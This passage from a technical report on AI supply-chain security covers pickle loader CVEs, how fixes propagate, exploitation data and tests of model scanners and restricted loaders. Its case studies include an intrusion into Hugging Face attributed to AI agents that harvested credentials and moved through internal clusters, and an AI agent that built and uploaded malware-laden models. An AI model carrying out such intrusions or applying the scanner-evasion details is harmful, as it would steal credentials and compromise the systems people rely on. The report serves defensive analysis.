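Copied mistakes also affect severity statistics. Each affected project needs its own CVE, so one unsafe pattern led to at least four, for Llama Stack, vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and Max Server. Flaws that let attackers run code are usually rated severe, so one mistake could lead to several severe CVEs in a category of AI software where developers often borrow from each other.

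The Llama Stack flaw is also a rare case of one vulnerability having two very different severity scores. The Hacker News (2025) lists scores of 6.3 and 9.3, so the flaw would count as medium in one database and critical in another. The scores may come from different organisations or versions of CVSS.

SGLang's later history shows how long an unsafe pattern can last. In March 2026, CERT/CC published a note on three more pickle flaws, two of which an unauthenticated attacker could exploit over the network if certain features were enabled. Orca Security, whose researcher found the flaws, reported at the time that the maintainers had not responded and no official fix existed. By 7 April, the CERT/CC note listed version 0.5.10 as the solution.

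A month later, CERT/CC published *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026). One of these flaws again involved pickle, in a part of the server that accepts connections from any network by default. Another involved a similar Python format. CERT/CC had notified the project on 2 April and knew of no fix on 18 May. In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another case, also without a fix. The maintainers had begun to replace pickle throughout the server, but the setting that disables it was not enabled by default.

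These flaws are in different parts of SGLang, and CERT/CC does not trace them to vLLM. They may be new uses of a method that was already common in the project. That would make them harder to eliminate, because correcting the copied file would not fix code developers have since written the same way.

### How far each route reaches and how fast fixes travel

| Route | Measured reach | How a fix reaches users | Evidence on speed |
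|---|---|---|---|
| Model reused as it is | 5,040 repositories mention a flagged model; the researchers found 553 loading steps they consider vulnerable | The publisher replaces the file, and programs fetch it at their next download | None |
| Derived model | 419 declared descendants of flagged models | Each publisher has to correct their own model | 4 of 24 descendants of one classifier moved to safetensors |
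| Shared library | 25 of 33 language model projects allow a vulnerable version | The project updates its requirements, and users reinstall | Median of 11 days, among projects that updated |
| Copied code | At least six inference servers | Each project has to find and correct its own copy | Eight months from Meta's fix to Modular's; new SGLang cases 21 months after Meta's |
| Package or container image | 185 packages from repositories that mention a flagged model | The builder makes a new package, and users install it | None |

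The reach figures count different things, so they can't be ranked. The evidence on speed is more useful but patchy.

The median of 11 days for library updates makes maintenance look better than it is. Liu and colleagues measured how long projects took to adopt a corrected package after its release, but they found vulnerability-related changes in only nine of the 52 repositories. The median therefore excludes the other 43, some of which may be code that researchers released with a paper and then stopped maintaining. Even among the nine, one update took 502 days.

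Delays also occur before that stage. The 890 vulnerabilities had existed for a median of 56 months before disclosure, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. Package developers had a fix ready before disclosure in 68.9% of cases. In another 28%, the fix came after disclosure, typically 25 days later, and 3.1% were never fixed. Wang and colleagues found that some fixes fail.

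When a model is reused unchanged, a fix could in principle reach the programs that use it faster than by any other route. If the publisher of the sentiment classifier replaced the pickle file with a safetensors file, programs that fetch the latest version would get it without code changes, but programs that have pinned an earlier version or kept a local copy would not. A malicious update would spread just as quickly in the same way.

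A correction to the classifier would not reach its 24 descendants, because each is a separate upload with its own owner. If the problem were a backdoor in the weights, each owner would also have to retrain. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* similarly found that, in developers' discussions, problems with models and data often had no concrete solution.

Containers also delay fixes. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that many training and serving systems share a base image, such as those NVIDIA publishes, so a single fix to that image can benefit all of them. But an existing container keeps the old files until its owner rebuilds it. The owner may not know to rebuild it, because an image can combine several others and need not come with a complete list of its contents.

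Package managers record which software depends on which libraries, and tools such as GitHub's Dependabot use those records to warn developers about known flaws. Nguyen and colleagues found no equivalent for models. They suggest adding scanners' warnings to the download functions, because Keras, TensorFlow, Diffusers and several other frameworks all use the same few Hugging Face functions to fetch models.

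## Attack reports and records of exploitation

Few severe vulnerabilities lead to a known attack. Google's analysts have seen attackers use about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, including only a handful of vulnerabilities in AI software. Most of the best-documented attacks on the AI supply chain began when attackers gained the ability to publish a trusted package or uploaded a harmful file themselves, rather than with a CVE.

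### How often attackers use recorded flaws

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares vulnerabilities disclosed since January 2025 with the attacks that Google's analysts have observed. The analysts recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The 141 are 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in those eight months, over which monthly disclosures doubled from 5,045 to 10,740. The rate of exploitation has probably not risen since 2025, when the 127 exploited vulnerabilities were equal to 0.26% of the 48,164 CVEs that Girnus and colleagues list for that year.

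Google uses its own risk ratings instead of CVSS, so its figures don't directly show how many severe flaws attackers exploited, but they do allow a rough upper limit. About half of recent CVEs are severe. Even if every flaw known to have been exploited were severe, that would be at most about one in 215 severe flaws.

In many of those cases, attackers exploited the flaw before it had a severity score. Google counts an average of 11 zero-days a month in 2026, which are flaws that attackers used before a fix was available. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) gives an average of 18 a month for all exploited flaws. Attackers began using the other seven or so only after disclosure, which is roughly one in every 1,100 disclosed flaws. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) cites Mandiant, Google's incident response company, as reporting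 that exploitation now begins an average of seven days before the patch.

Google's analysts rate far fewer flaws above medium than CVSS does. They rated about 97% of the 2026 vulnerabilities low or medium risk, yet 75 of the 141 exploited ones were rated high risk. On these figures, attackers exploited about 4% of the flaws rated above medium, many times the upper limit on the share of severe CVEs exploited. Part of the difference may arise because analysts have good reason to raise a flaw's rating after seeing it attacked.

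Google tracked 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI software over the 20 months, more than 1,500 of them from 2026. That leaves fewer than 580 from 2025. Girnus and colleagues at Trend Micro, who counted more broadly, found 2,130 for that year, many of them in graphics drivers.

Agent orchestration frameworks, which connect models to tools and data, account for 782 of the vulnerabilities from 2026. Another 212 are in software that runs models and answers requests. Nearly a quarter of these come from interfaces that don't verify users' identities, or from servers that outsiders can trick into sending requests for them. The remaining 500 or so are in other AI software.

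Google has confirmed attacks on only a handful of the 2,076. If that means five to ten, the rate is 0.24% to 0.48%, about the same as for software in general or somewhat higher. Help Net Security names three:

- CVE-2026-42271, a command injection flaw in LiteLLM, lets an attacker take over the machine and steal the keys stored there. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes an organisation's requests to many different language models.
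- CVE-2025-3248 and CVE-2026-5027 are both in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. Between them they let an attacker run code remotely and write files to the machine.

All three vulnerabilities give an attacker a great deal of control, so their severity ratings reflect what the attackers wanted. None of them involves loading a downloaded model. An attacker who can reach a Langflow server doesn't need to wait for someone to open a file.

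Google has not yet seen a zero-day attack on AI infrastructure, so the known victims could in principle have updated first, though they may not have had long to do so. One group of attackers was exploiting a command injection flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week. Liu and colleagues saw few language model projects adopt security fixes, and the median delay among those that did was 11 days. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that Google later found AI agents can compare software before and after an update, work out what the update fixed and build an attack.

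### Why the recorded number is a minimum

A flaw is recorded as exploited only if someone notices the attack, works out which flaw the attacker used, and either tells others or has the attack investigated by a company such as Google. Some attacks are missed at each step. A small firm whose Langflow server leaked its keys may notice only an unexpected bill from a cloud provider. Even if it finds the intruder, its logs may not show how they got in.

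Attackers have also had little time to exploit recently disclosed vulnerabilities. More than 21,000 of the 2026 vulnerabilities, about a third of the total, were disclosed in July and August, and Google's data end in August. Attackers will have exploited some of them since.

Any list of exploited CVEs would also miss attacks through some flaws in hosted services. Google notes that cloud providers often do not request a CVE when they fix a flaw that AI found in their own systems.

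These omissions could make the true rate several times higher, but it would still be below 5% of all disclosures unless analysts miss more than 20 exploited flaws for each one they find.

### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics publishes a widely used library for object detection models. An attacker exploited a script injection flaw in the project's automated GitHub workflow to get into the system that builds its releases. Somebody had already reported the flaw, according to Vumetric's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024). The attacker added a program that mines cryptocurrency on the user's machine, and the project's build system packaged it into a normal release.

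Users downloaded the malicious package from PyPI, the Python Package Index, where Python's installer gets most packages. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that the first malicious version was available for about 12 hours. The maintainers replaced it with a version meant to be safe, but they had not found the source of the problem. ReversingLabs points out that the replacement contained the same malware. It stayed up for another hour.

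Two days later the attacker published two more malicious versions to PyPI, this time without using the build system. ReversingLabs thinks the attacker probably used a PyPI token stolen in the first intrusion. Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, blames the new releases on the project's failure to replace such tokens. The third version was available for about eight hours, which brought users' exposure to the first three versions alone to roughly 21 hours.

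Nobody has published a reliable number of victims. One user reported that their processor was running at full capacity, and developers of other applications found the cryptominer in their own software. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) describes the number of victims only as potentially substantial. The Ultralytics package's roughly 60 million downloads cover its whole history, not just the period of the compromise.

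The attack exploited a software flaw in the supplier's build scripts. Users could not have found it in their own systems because nobody installs those scripts. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) confirms that the attacker used no flaw in the registry.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

The compromise of LiteLLM started with Trivy, a security scanner. A criminal group called TeamPCP stole an access token from Trivy through a badly configured GitHub workflow. Akamai reports that the group used the token about three weeks later, on 19 March. LiteLLM ran Trivy to check its releases, and the tampered scanner exposed LiteLLM's PyPI token. On 24 March the group used that token to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

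Both versions searched the machine for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to a server the attackers controlled. A gateway is a useful target for this because it holds an organisation's keys to several AI providers, but Trend Micro found that the campaign had not specifically targeted AI. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that the campaign also compromised packages on the JavaScript registry npm, another security scanner, and Telnyx, a communications library whose malicious versions appeared on 27 March.

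Sources disagree about how long the malicious LiteLLM versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more believable because PyPI runs the registry, and because the shorter period would have ended at about 11:19, before anyone is known to have noticed the malware. According to Integrity360, researchers at FutureSearch found it at 11:48.

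The download counts differ for the same reason. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites a count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the longer period. PyPI's total is about 780 a minute, against a normal rate of around 1,700 a minute for all versions of LiteLLM. PyPI concludes from this that 40% to 50% of installations were fetching whatever version was newest.

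The number of victims can't be determined from these downloads, some of which may have been for people who never chose LiteLLM. In the analysis Willison cites, 2,337 packages depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them had version requirements that would have allowed a malicious release to be installed. Customers using LiteLLM's official container image were safe because its requirements named exact versions.

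According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Google found that TeamPCP made money from the stolen cloud keys and GitHub tokens by partnering with ransomware groups. No public list of the affected organisations exists.

LiteLLM's notice doesn't include a CVE, but the malicious releases are listed in Python's advisory database as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), so tools that read that database can detect them. CVE-2026-42271, the LiteLLM flaw that Google lists as exploited, is a separate problem. On 24 March, people got the malware by promptly installing the newest version, which is the usual response to a flaw like CVE-2026-42271.

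### A fake OpenAI model, May 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. A copy soon appeared on Hugging Face under the publisher name "Open-OSS", and its description matched the original almost word for word. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that visitors to the page were told to run a setup script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials.

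The repository reached first place on the hub's trending list within 18 hours, helped by a download count that was probably fake. Hugging Face then disabled the repository. Investigators found six more repositories with a similar script, all from one account and mostly named after well-known models.

The number of people who ran the script is unknown. The attack didn't depend on a flaw in a loader, and keeping AI libraries up to date wouldn't have protected most victims. They believed the model came from OpenAI and followed the instructions.

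### Hugging Face's dataset processing, July 2026

Hugging Face was itself attacked in July 2026, because a hub also opens files that strangers upload. The attacker uploaded a dataset built to misuse Hugging Face's automatic dataset processing. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the dataset exploited two ways of running code on a processing machine.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which corrects part of this account. The first method only read files. The dataset used HDF5, a scientific data format that can refer to data in other files, and its references pointed to files on the machine processing it. Their contents included the machine's environment settings, where programs often keep passwords and keys. The second method used a template in the dataset's configuration to run code.

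From that one machine, the attacker collected credentials and moved into several of Hugging Face's internal clusters over a weekend. The security company Elastic dates the whole intrusion to 9–13 July. The attacker was a system of AI agents. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models were behind it.

Hugging Face found no sign that the intruder had changed public models or datasets, and it also checked its published packages and container images. According to Elastic, the intruder accessed customer content only in five datasets containing solutions to test challenges. The harm to users was therefore small, but an intruder in the hub's systems might have been able to alter models that people download from trusted publishers.

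The disclosure doesn't include a CVE, and the company closed both routes on its own servers. The code-execution route would have a CVSS score of 8.8 if rated as a network attack that needs only an ordinary account, with full impact and no change of scope. A severe flaw can cause a serious intrusion without appearing in any count of severe CVEs.

### Credential-stealing models, November 2026

On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published what looked like a fine-tuned version of a small Llama model. The files contained a credential-stealing program. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a summary of research by JFrog, says the program could start through the publisher's Python code, pickle files or the chat template.

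Current versions of PyTorch block the pickle files by default, and current versions of Transformers confine the template, although some other servers don't. The Python code still runs if the user has switched on `trust_remote_code`.

JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent built and uploaded a malicious model, then tested it 14 seconds later on its own system, the first machine to run the malware. The test sent the agent's access key and database password to a repository on Hugging Face, where JFrog's researchers found them. Five hours after the first model, the same account published another that contained only code and no weights, and the hub showed no warning for it.

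Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no data stolen from anyone else and reported no CVE. The person directing the agent remains unidentified.

### How the attackers got in

| Case | Way in | How long it lasted | Known victims | CVE named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics | Flaw in the project's build workflow, then probably a stolen token | About 21 hours for three of the four versions | Some users, no total | None |
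| LiteLLM | Token stolen through a tampered security scanner | 2 hours 32 minutes | Organisations whose keys were sold or used, no total | None |
| Fake Privacy Filter | Lookalike name | At least 18 hours | Unknown | None |
| Hugging Face | Malicious dataset | About five days | Hugging Face, plus five customer datasets | None |
| Credential-stealing models | Malicious models | Less than a day | None except the attacker | None |

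None of the five attacks is known to have begun with a severe CVE. The LiteLLM attack began with a stolen token, the fake Privacy Filter with a lookalike name, and two others with malicious uploads. The Ultralytics attack came closest to exploiting a conventional vulnerability, because the attacker got in through a reported flaw.

These five cases were chosen because they were well publicised, so they may not be representative. All five are also supply chain attacks, where stolen tokens and harmful uploads are to be expected. The exploited flaws that Google reported in LiteLLM and Langflow show that attackers also exploit CVEs in AI software. But an organisation that ranked its risks only by CVSS would not have listed any of the five incidents beforehand. It might have worked through hundreds of severe flaws that nobody was attacking while its build system installed the newest, compromised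 release of LiteLLM.

CVSS can still help an organisation choose which of two known flaws to fix first, because attackers prefer flaws that give them control of a machine. It works better alongside evidence of exploitation and some knowledge of which systems outsiders can reach. JFrog's lower ratings for many critical CVEs also suggest that the local setup matters a great deal. For packages and models, an organisation needs to assess separately who can publish a new version and what that version could reach once installed.

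### What goes unreported

Case reports can't show how common attacks are, because nobody knows how many attempts there were. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day and says that most malware arrives in new packages rather than established ones such as LiteLLM. Malware in new packages rarely gets a detailed report, so the well-known cases make takeovers of popular packages look more common than they are and provide little evidence of how often cruder attacks succeed.

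Victim counts can be too high or too low. Malspark counts every download as a victim in the title of its scan report, which ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) links to. But infected people may never find out, and companies that do may have reasons to keep quiet.

Several of these attacks were discovered because the attackers were careless or their malware had obvious effects. Cryptocurrency mining slowed people's machines. The LiteLLM malware had a bug that made it copy itself until a FutureSearch computer crashed, and the November agent published its own keys. A program that copied one cloud key and then deleted itself might have gone unnoticed in all three cases. Near misses also go unrecorded, because a company whose settings blocked a malicious model has little to report and may not know that it was a target.

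None of the five attacks relied on altered weights. An attack that did would be much harder to spot, since a model that occasionally suggests insecure code doesn't crash computers or contact an unfamiliar server.

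## Tests of safeguards and surveys of their use

Seven safeguards can protect someone who downloads a model, from choosing a source to keeping an inventory so they can find the model later. Researchers have tested two of them, file scanning and restricted loading, fairly thoroughly. Both stop most malicious pickle files in tests, but they often reject harmless models too, and neither can detect altered weights.

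| Safeguard | Loader flaw | Malicious artefact | Altered model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and pinning the source | Keeps out some crafted files | Prevents a later swap, but not harm that was there from the start | Same as for malicious artefacts |
| Checking a signature | No help if the signer made the crafted file | Reveals changes made after signing | Reveals changes made after signing |
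| Scanning files | Finds some crafted files | Finds most of them in tests | Can find altered templates or code, but not altered weights |
| Data-only format | Gives the loader less to get wrong | Keeps code out of the weight file, but not out of other files | None |
| Restricted loading | Fails if the restriction itself has a flaw | Blocks code in the weight file | None |
| Isolation at run time | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Leaves the output unchanged |
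| Inventory | Shows which systems need the fix | Shows who has the file | Shows which products use the model |

### Pinning and signing

Whether a model is scanned before a user downloads it depends on the hub. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) compared the documentation of five hubs and found active scanning only at Hugging Face. Kaggle relies mainly on running models in isolated notebooks on its own servers, which does not protect users who download the files. PyTorch Hub fetches models from GitHub and runs the publisher's loading code without any check.

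Pinning means telling the loader to fetch one exact version, usually by commit hash, instead of the latest. It blocks files swapped in later, but also later corrections.

A user also has to pin everything the model depends on. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an adapter depends on a particular base model, and a prompt on a particular output format, but no package manager tracks these links. If a team pins the base model but lets the adapter update automatically, the combination it tested can change without warning. Customers of a hosted model may be unable to pin a version. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, while customers could not return to the earlier version.

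The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, offers a model-signing tool that lists the hash of every file in a model's folder and signs the list. Replacing the chat template therefore invalidates the signature, just as replacing the weights would.

A valid signature would not have protected users in the recent Ultralytics attack, because the project's own build system packaged the malware and a signing step in that system would have signed it. Signed statements about training are even weaker because, as Cesarano and Monperrus explain, nobody can reproduce a trained model bit for bit to check them.

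The large studies of Hugging Face recorded file formats but not signatures, so it is unclear how many publishers sign their models. Signatures protect only users who verify them, and the study of downstream code found no common pattern that included a check of origin or integrity.

### Comparative tests of scanners

In *DITTO*, the most recent comparison of scanners, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their own scanner, also called DITTO, against PickleScan (used by Hugging Face), ModelScan (developed by Protect AI) and Fickling. The test set had 959 harmless pickle models and 92 malicious ones. About a third of the models came from a set that Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) collected for *PickleBall*, a study of restricted loading.

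The older scanners look mainly at which Python functions a file imports. DITTO simulates loading the file without running anything dangerous and records how the file would use each function. A language model then checks the relevant part of the record to assess whether the file does anything besides rebuild a model.

Qin and colleagues calculated error rates only for files that a scanner could read, which makes the older scanners look better than they were. The published percentages are precise enough to recover the underlying counts.

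| Scanner | Malicious: flagged | Malicious: passed as clean | Malicious: no verdict | Harmless: flagged | Harmless: no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 76 | 7 | 9 | 37 | 209 |
| PickleScan | 84 | 0 | 8 | 272 | 10 |
| Fickling | 82 | 1 | 9 | 951 | 3 |
| DITTO (average of three runs) | 92 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

ModelScan's published false alarm rate is 4.9%, against 28.7% for PickleScan, but the two are much closer if a user also holds back every file the scanner could not read, as a careful user would. ModelScan would then hold back 246 of the 959 harmless models (26%) and PickleScan 282 (29%). ModelScan would still let seven malicious models through. Fickling would hold back nearly everything, so its result is almost no use to a user.

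DITTO did best by a wide margin, but its developers also built the test set, which includes a type of attack they discovered. Its accuracy also depends on the language model inside it. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the default, it caught all 92 malicious models. With GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of them, and with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no errors. In seven of the 20 false alarms from the three main runs, the language model gave a verdict of malicious even though its own reasoning had found nothing malicious. DITTO is also slower, taking about four seconds per model compared with a quarter of a second or less for the others.

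Malicious models make up 9% of this test set, but they are much rarer on a real hub. The MalHug study found 76 malicious models among roughly 336,000 in pickle-based formats, or about one in 4,400. At that rate, DITTO would raise about 32 false alarms for each malicious model it caught, and PickleScan would raise nearly 1,300. A company that scans a few dozen models a year could investigate every DITTO alarm, but a hub with millions of models could not.

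Qin and other university researchers found Hugging Face scan results for 8,859 pickle files in popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The hub marked 2,998 of the files (34%) "caution" and 21 "unsafe". All 21 "unsafe" files count as harmless in the researchers' test set, which supports JFrog's earlier claim that nearly all such labels are false alarms.

Digregorio and colleagues tested Hugging Face's scanners with the company's permission. They uploaded seven harmful test files and four harmless ones, several weeks after the flaws had become public. The hub labeled two of the harmful files "Safe" and never gave a third file a final label. It labeled two of the harmless files "Unsafe". The test cannot give a general error rate because it used so few files, all chosen to be difficult. It does show that "Safe" on a model's page may mean only that no scanner flagged the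 file, which is weaker than a finding that the file is clean.

### Data-only formats

A weight file published in the safetensors format does not need to be scanned for code. Kellas and colleagues report that the format has also passed independent security audits. The rest of the repository still needs checking, including any older weight files left beside the new one.

Most older repositories have kept their PyTorch files. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,032 repositories that were created before safetensors existed and were still active in 2024. By August 2024, roughly 400 of them had added a safetensors file, nearly always by accepting an automatic conversion from a Hugging Face tool. Of these, 98.7% still had the old PyTorch file, so a program that specifies the old file by name will still open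 it instead of the safer one.

The conversion tool offered safetensors files to about 35,000 repositories. Owners accepted 13.9% of the offers and left 83.5% open. Acceptance rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Casey and colleagues suggest that developers may not trust the tool or the format. But anyone can request a conversion of anyone else's public model, so many owners may never have looked at a request they did not make.

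Developers hesitate to convert models partly for technical reasons. In the few conversion requests they discussed at any length, their main concern was whether the converted model still worked. Some reported files that would not load or models that performed worse. One developer cared more about the format's loading speed than its security, which suggests that a safer format spreads faster if it has another advantage.

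Newer repositories use pickle much less. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. Qin and colleagues applied nearly the same popularity threshold to 10,023 repositories created from July 2025 to June 2026 and found pickle in 9.3%. The first study included repositories of every age, so the figures describe different populations, but together they suggest that new publishers are moving away from pickle while old files remain in circulation. Some of the other 91% use GGUF rather than safetensors. One of the remaining pickle models, published by OpenAI, has 7.2 million downloads a month.

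A model format that looks like plain data can also allow code to run. Digregorio and colleagues examined Keras's current format and Skops, a format for models made with the scikit-learn library. Both describe the model in JSON, a text format that cannot run code by itself. But their loaders use the description to rebuild Python objects and functions, so safety depends on how strictly the loaders check it. The researchers found six flaws that let a crafted model run code, which led to seven CVEs with severity scores from 7.3 to 8.7. The developers have fixed all of them.

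Google's security team declined to fix the third Keras flaw, in which the loader ignored the "safe mode" setting for files in an older format. The team told the researchers that it no longer treated the setting as a security boundary. In an exchange about one of the Keras flaws, it wrote that "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". The researchers then reported the third flaw to the Keras developers, who fixed it. Safetensors avoids such flaws by storing only numbers, though the network's design may still come from the publisher's code.

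### Restricted loading

A restricted loader lets a pickle file use only approved functions. PyTorch's loader uses one short list for all models, so it also blocks harmless models from libraries that need functions outside the list.

PickleBall analyses each library's source code and makes a separate list of the classes and functions that a benign model from that library could need. When a model refers to anything else, PickleBall substitutes a placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use the placeholder. Many models can therefore load without some unimportant part, such as a record of training settings.

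Kellas and colleagues tested both loaders on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. They counted PickleBall as having loaded a harmless model only if the model also gave the same answer as it did without restrictions. They ran two scanners, ModelScan and ModelTracer, on the same files. ModelTracer loads a model and monitors what it does.

| Tool | Malicious models stopped or flagged (of 84) | Harmless models accepted (of 252) |
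|---|---|---|
| ModelTracer | 44 (52%) | 252 (100%) |
| ModelScan | 75 (89%) | 236 (94%) |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 84 (100%) | 157 (62%) |
| PickleBall | 84 (100%) | 201 (80%) |

The restricted loaders blocked every malicious file, but they also rejected many more harmless ones. For security, accepting a malicious model is the worse error, because the user may have every password on the machine stolen, whereas rejecting a harmless model only loses the user some time. Qin and colleagues later examined one of the 84 models labelled malicious and concluded that it was harmless. If they are right, both loaders wrongly rejected it.

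PyTorch's loader does better in ordinary use than its 62% success rate in this test. All 95 of its failures came from four libraries: flair for text, PyAnnote for audio, and two versions of the YOLO object detector. It loaded every model from the other twelve. In a separate check of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, Kellas and colleagues found that 84.6% contained no model that the loader would reject. PickleBall did better only on those four libraries, where it loaded 46 of the 95 models that PyTorch's loader could not. It failed to load two models from another library, both of which PyTorch's loader had accepted.

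When a safeguard stops models from loading, developers may disable it. Flair's developers switched off PyTorch's restriction in their own loading function so that their models would work. Anyone who uses that function gets unrestricted loading, whatever PyTorch's default is. A stricter list could therefore leave some users less safe if it leads more libraries to do the same. PickleBall avoids part of this problem with little loss of speed. It analyses each library once, which takes a median of 14 seconds, and adds about 2% to loading time.

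Neither loader fully protects against code in a model file. An attacker might combine approved functions in a harmful way, though Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack. A loader's restrictions can also contain a mistake, as PyTorch's did until version 2.6.

### Isolation

Isolation means running the model where harmful code can reach little of value, for example in a container with no passwords and no internet access. It helps even when every earlier safeguard has missed the malicious code, because it doesn't require anyone to recognise the attack. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, by contrast, credentials on one processing machine gave access to other internal systems.

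There is little evidence on how well isolation works for models. The two comparative tests above covered scanners and restricted loaders, and neither measured how much damage a malicious model could do from inside a container. That damage would depend heavily on the setup, since a container that holds the company's cloud keys offers little protection against a program that steals them.

Nguyen and colleagues' study of developers' security discussions found that people suggest isolation but seldom adopt its stronger forms because they are complex. Simpler measures, such as running a container without administrator rights, were easier to find. Some users weaken their isolation by accident. One developer reported that users of the image generation tool ComfyUI had exposed more than 1,000 installations to the public internet through a single start-up option.

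### Inventories and recalls

When a model turns out to be harmful, its users need to know where they have installed it. A software bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of the parts in a product, can help them find it. The two main standards for these lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, both have fields for AI models and datasets. The Australian guidance, as revised in March 2026, recommends a register of approved versions, which can serve the same purpose inside one organisation.

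Nguyen and colleagues consider AI bills of materials promising but immature, particularly for security information. They want each one to include the model's design and known weaknesses, the origin and processing of its data, and the outside services it depends on. Much of this information doesn't exist in usable form. In the other study by Nguyen and colleagues, most of the flagged models have no declared parent, so a bill of materials built from the hub's records would often leave out the model's ancestry. Cesarano and Monperrus add that existing systems for signed build records, such as SLSA and in-toto, can't represent a model with several parents from different organisations.

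No test appears to show that these inventories speed up a recall. The case for them rests on experience with ordinary software, where a list of packages lets a tool warn users about a known flaw. Researchers could test them by announcing that a particular model version was unsafe, then timing how long organisations with and without inventories took to find their copies. They would also have to count the copies each group missed, because a fast search of an incomplete list can give false confidence.

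Even a good inventory might help less with models than with libraries. A library usually keeps its name and version when someone installs it, but quantizing or merging a model creates new files with new hashes, so a search for the original hash won't find the modified model. An inventory would have to record what each model was made from, as well as which files are present.

### What developers discuss

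Developers talk about security far more often than they file CVEs. To study these discussions, Nguyen and colleagues collected about 2.2 million posts from Hugging Face and related GitHub projects, then trained a small language model to find the ones about security. It identified 312,868 posts, of which only 320, about one in 1,000, had a link to a CVE.

The total is somewhat too high. The researchers read a sample and found that 13.3% of the posts were not about security, which would put the true number in the set nearer 270,000. They also define security broadly, including accidental failures. The most common group of problems was incompatible software that crashed or became unstable, which many engineers would call a reliability problem.

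The researchers removed the irrelevant posts from their sample and sorted the remaining 753 by hand. They identified 32 types of issue and 24 types of solution, in four themes.

| Theme | Mentions of issues | Mentions of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and ecosystem | 339 | 289 |
| Model | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

There were nearly as many solutions as issues for packages and outside services. Developers know how to deal with an outdated package, though they don't always do it. There was one solution for every five issues with models, and one for every thirteen with data.

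The largest group of problems without a good answer, with 101 mentions, concerned control over a model's output. It included models that wrote insecure or malicious code and models that never stopped generating text. Manipulated inputs had 63 mentions and leaks of private data had 48. For problems with models, developers mostly proposed rewriting the prompt template or filtering the output. These solutions leave the model unchanged, as one would expect from people who did not train it and can't easily inspect its weights.

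Model loading also came up often, with 85 mentions of unsafe deserialization. For this problem, developers made concrete suggestions, including safetensors and a setting that must be switched on before pickle can be used.

These counts are better for comparing issues with solutions than for estimating how common each problem is. The researchers sampled about the same number of posts from each site, although GitHub supplied 97% of the full set, so the combined figures give Hugging Face much more weight than its share of the posts. People also post about problems they notice, so a backdoor may go unreported because it is less obvious than a crash.

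### How much people trust a "safe" setting

Digregorio and colleagues surveyed people who work with machine learning without telling them the study was about security. Of the 62 who completed the survey, 53 had loaded or shared models. These 53 saw short programs that load a shared model and rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would feel running them.

| Setting shown | Average comfort when off | Average comfort when on | Worried about code execution when off | Worried about code execution when on |
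|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras `safe_mode` | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch `weights_only` | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

Keras's setting had the larger effect, although PyTorch's is more restrictive. The researchers suggest that the name may be part of the reason. Respondents may also have worried because the survey pointed out that PyTorch's setting requires users to get the model's code separately. The survey's questions can't distinguish between these two explanations.

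Some of the extra comfort is justified, since both settings block common attacks. The result for PyTorch with the restriction off may be more worrying. A pickle file can then run any code, yet only 28 of 53 experienced users mentioned code execution as a concern. One difference is that the name `safe_mode=False` suggests a safety risk more clearly than `weights_only=False`.

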